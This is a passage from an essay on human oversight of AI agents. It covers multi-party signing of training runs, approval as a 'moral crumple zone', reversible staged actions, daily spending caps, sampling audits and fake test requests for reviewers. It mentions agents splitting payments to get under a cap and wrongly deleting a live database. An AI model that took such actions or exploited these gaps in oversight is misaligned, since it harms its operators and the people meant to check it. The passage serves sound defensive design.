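Requiring two of three signatures looks like a good compromise only if we assume that all three parties judge the run impartially. If the developer always signs its own plans, a dangerous run goes ahead when either of the other two mistakenly approves it. The chance of that is about 9.8%, nearly twice as high as with a single impartial approver. A better rule would require both outsiders to sign, or leave the developer's signature out of the count.

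The proposal also needs chips that will not run without a valid signature and that owners cannot easily modify. Otherwise, a developer might train the model on other chips. Sharing control gives each party a veto or a bargaining position, depending on the rule, so governments and companies would have to agree on who holds the keys.

### Approval as a ritual

Critics object that human approval can become a ritual that moves blame from the company to the person who approved the action. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

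The objection is persuasive when the approver has no time, no independent evidence or no real power to refuse. Yan's results suggest that users may not notice that their approval gives them little protection. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control, although those who wrote their own rules let through more of the actions that went beyond the task.

Designers can make the outcome depend less on each approval by *staging* actions so that people can reverse them for a while. A deletion could first move data to storage that the agent cannot reach, and permanently erase it 30 days later. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether people can recover from an action, which would help them save their attention for actions they cannot undo.

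Holding each payment for 24 hours gives a supplier or accountant time to object, but only if someone looks during that time. A delay is also unsuitable when the payment is for an emergency repair. A spending cap limits losses even if nobody is looking. An agent limited to $1,000 a day, in a company that checks its accounts weekly, can lose at most $7,000 before the next check. The cap has to apply to the daily total, because the agent could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones.

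*Sampling audits* let people examine a few completed actions carefully instead of approving them all quickly. Suppose 1% of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are wrong and an auditor examines 50 at random. If the auditor recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is about 39% on the first day and 97% within a week. If only one of the 1,000 actions is disastrous, the chance of finding it is only 5%, and the damage has already happened. Audits are therefore useful for frequent small errors, but rare irreversible ones need a limit that applies before the agent acts.

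Organisations can also test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that has no effect if approved. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The tests make dangerous requests more common, which should help reviewers stay alert, and they measure how many the reviewers catch. A company whose reviewers catch only 14%, as in Anthropic's experiment, should not rely on their approval to prevent an AI from wrongly deleting a live database.
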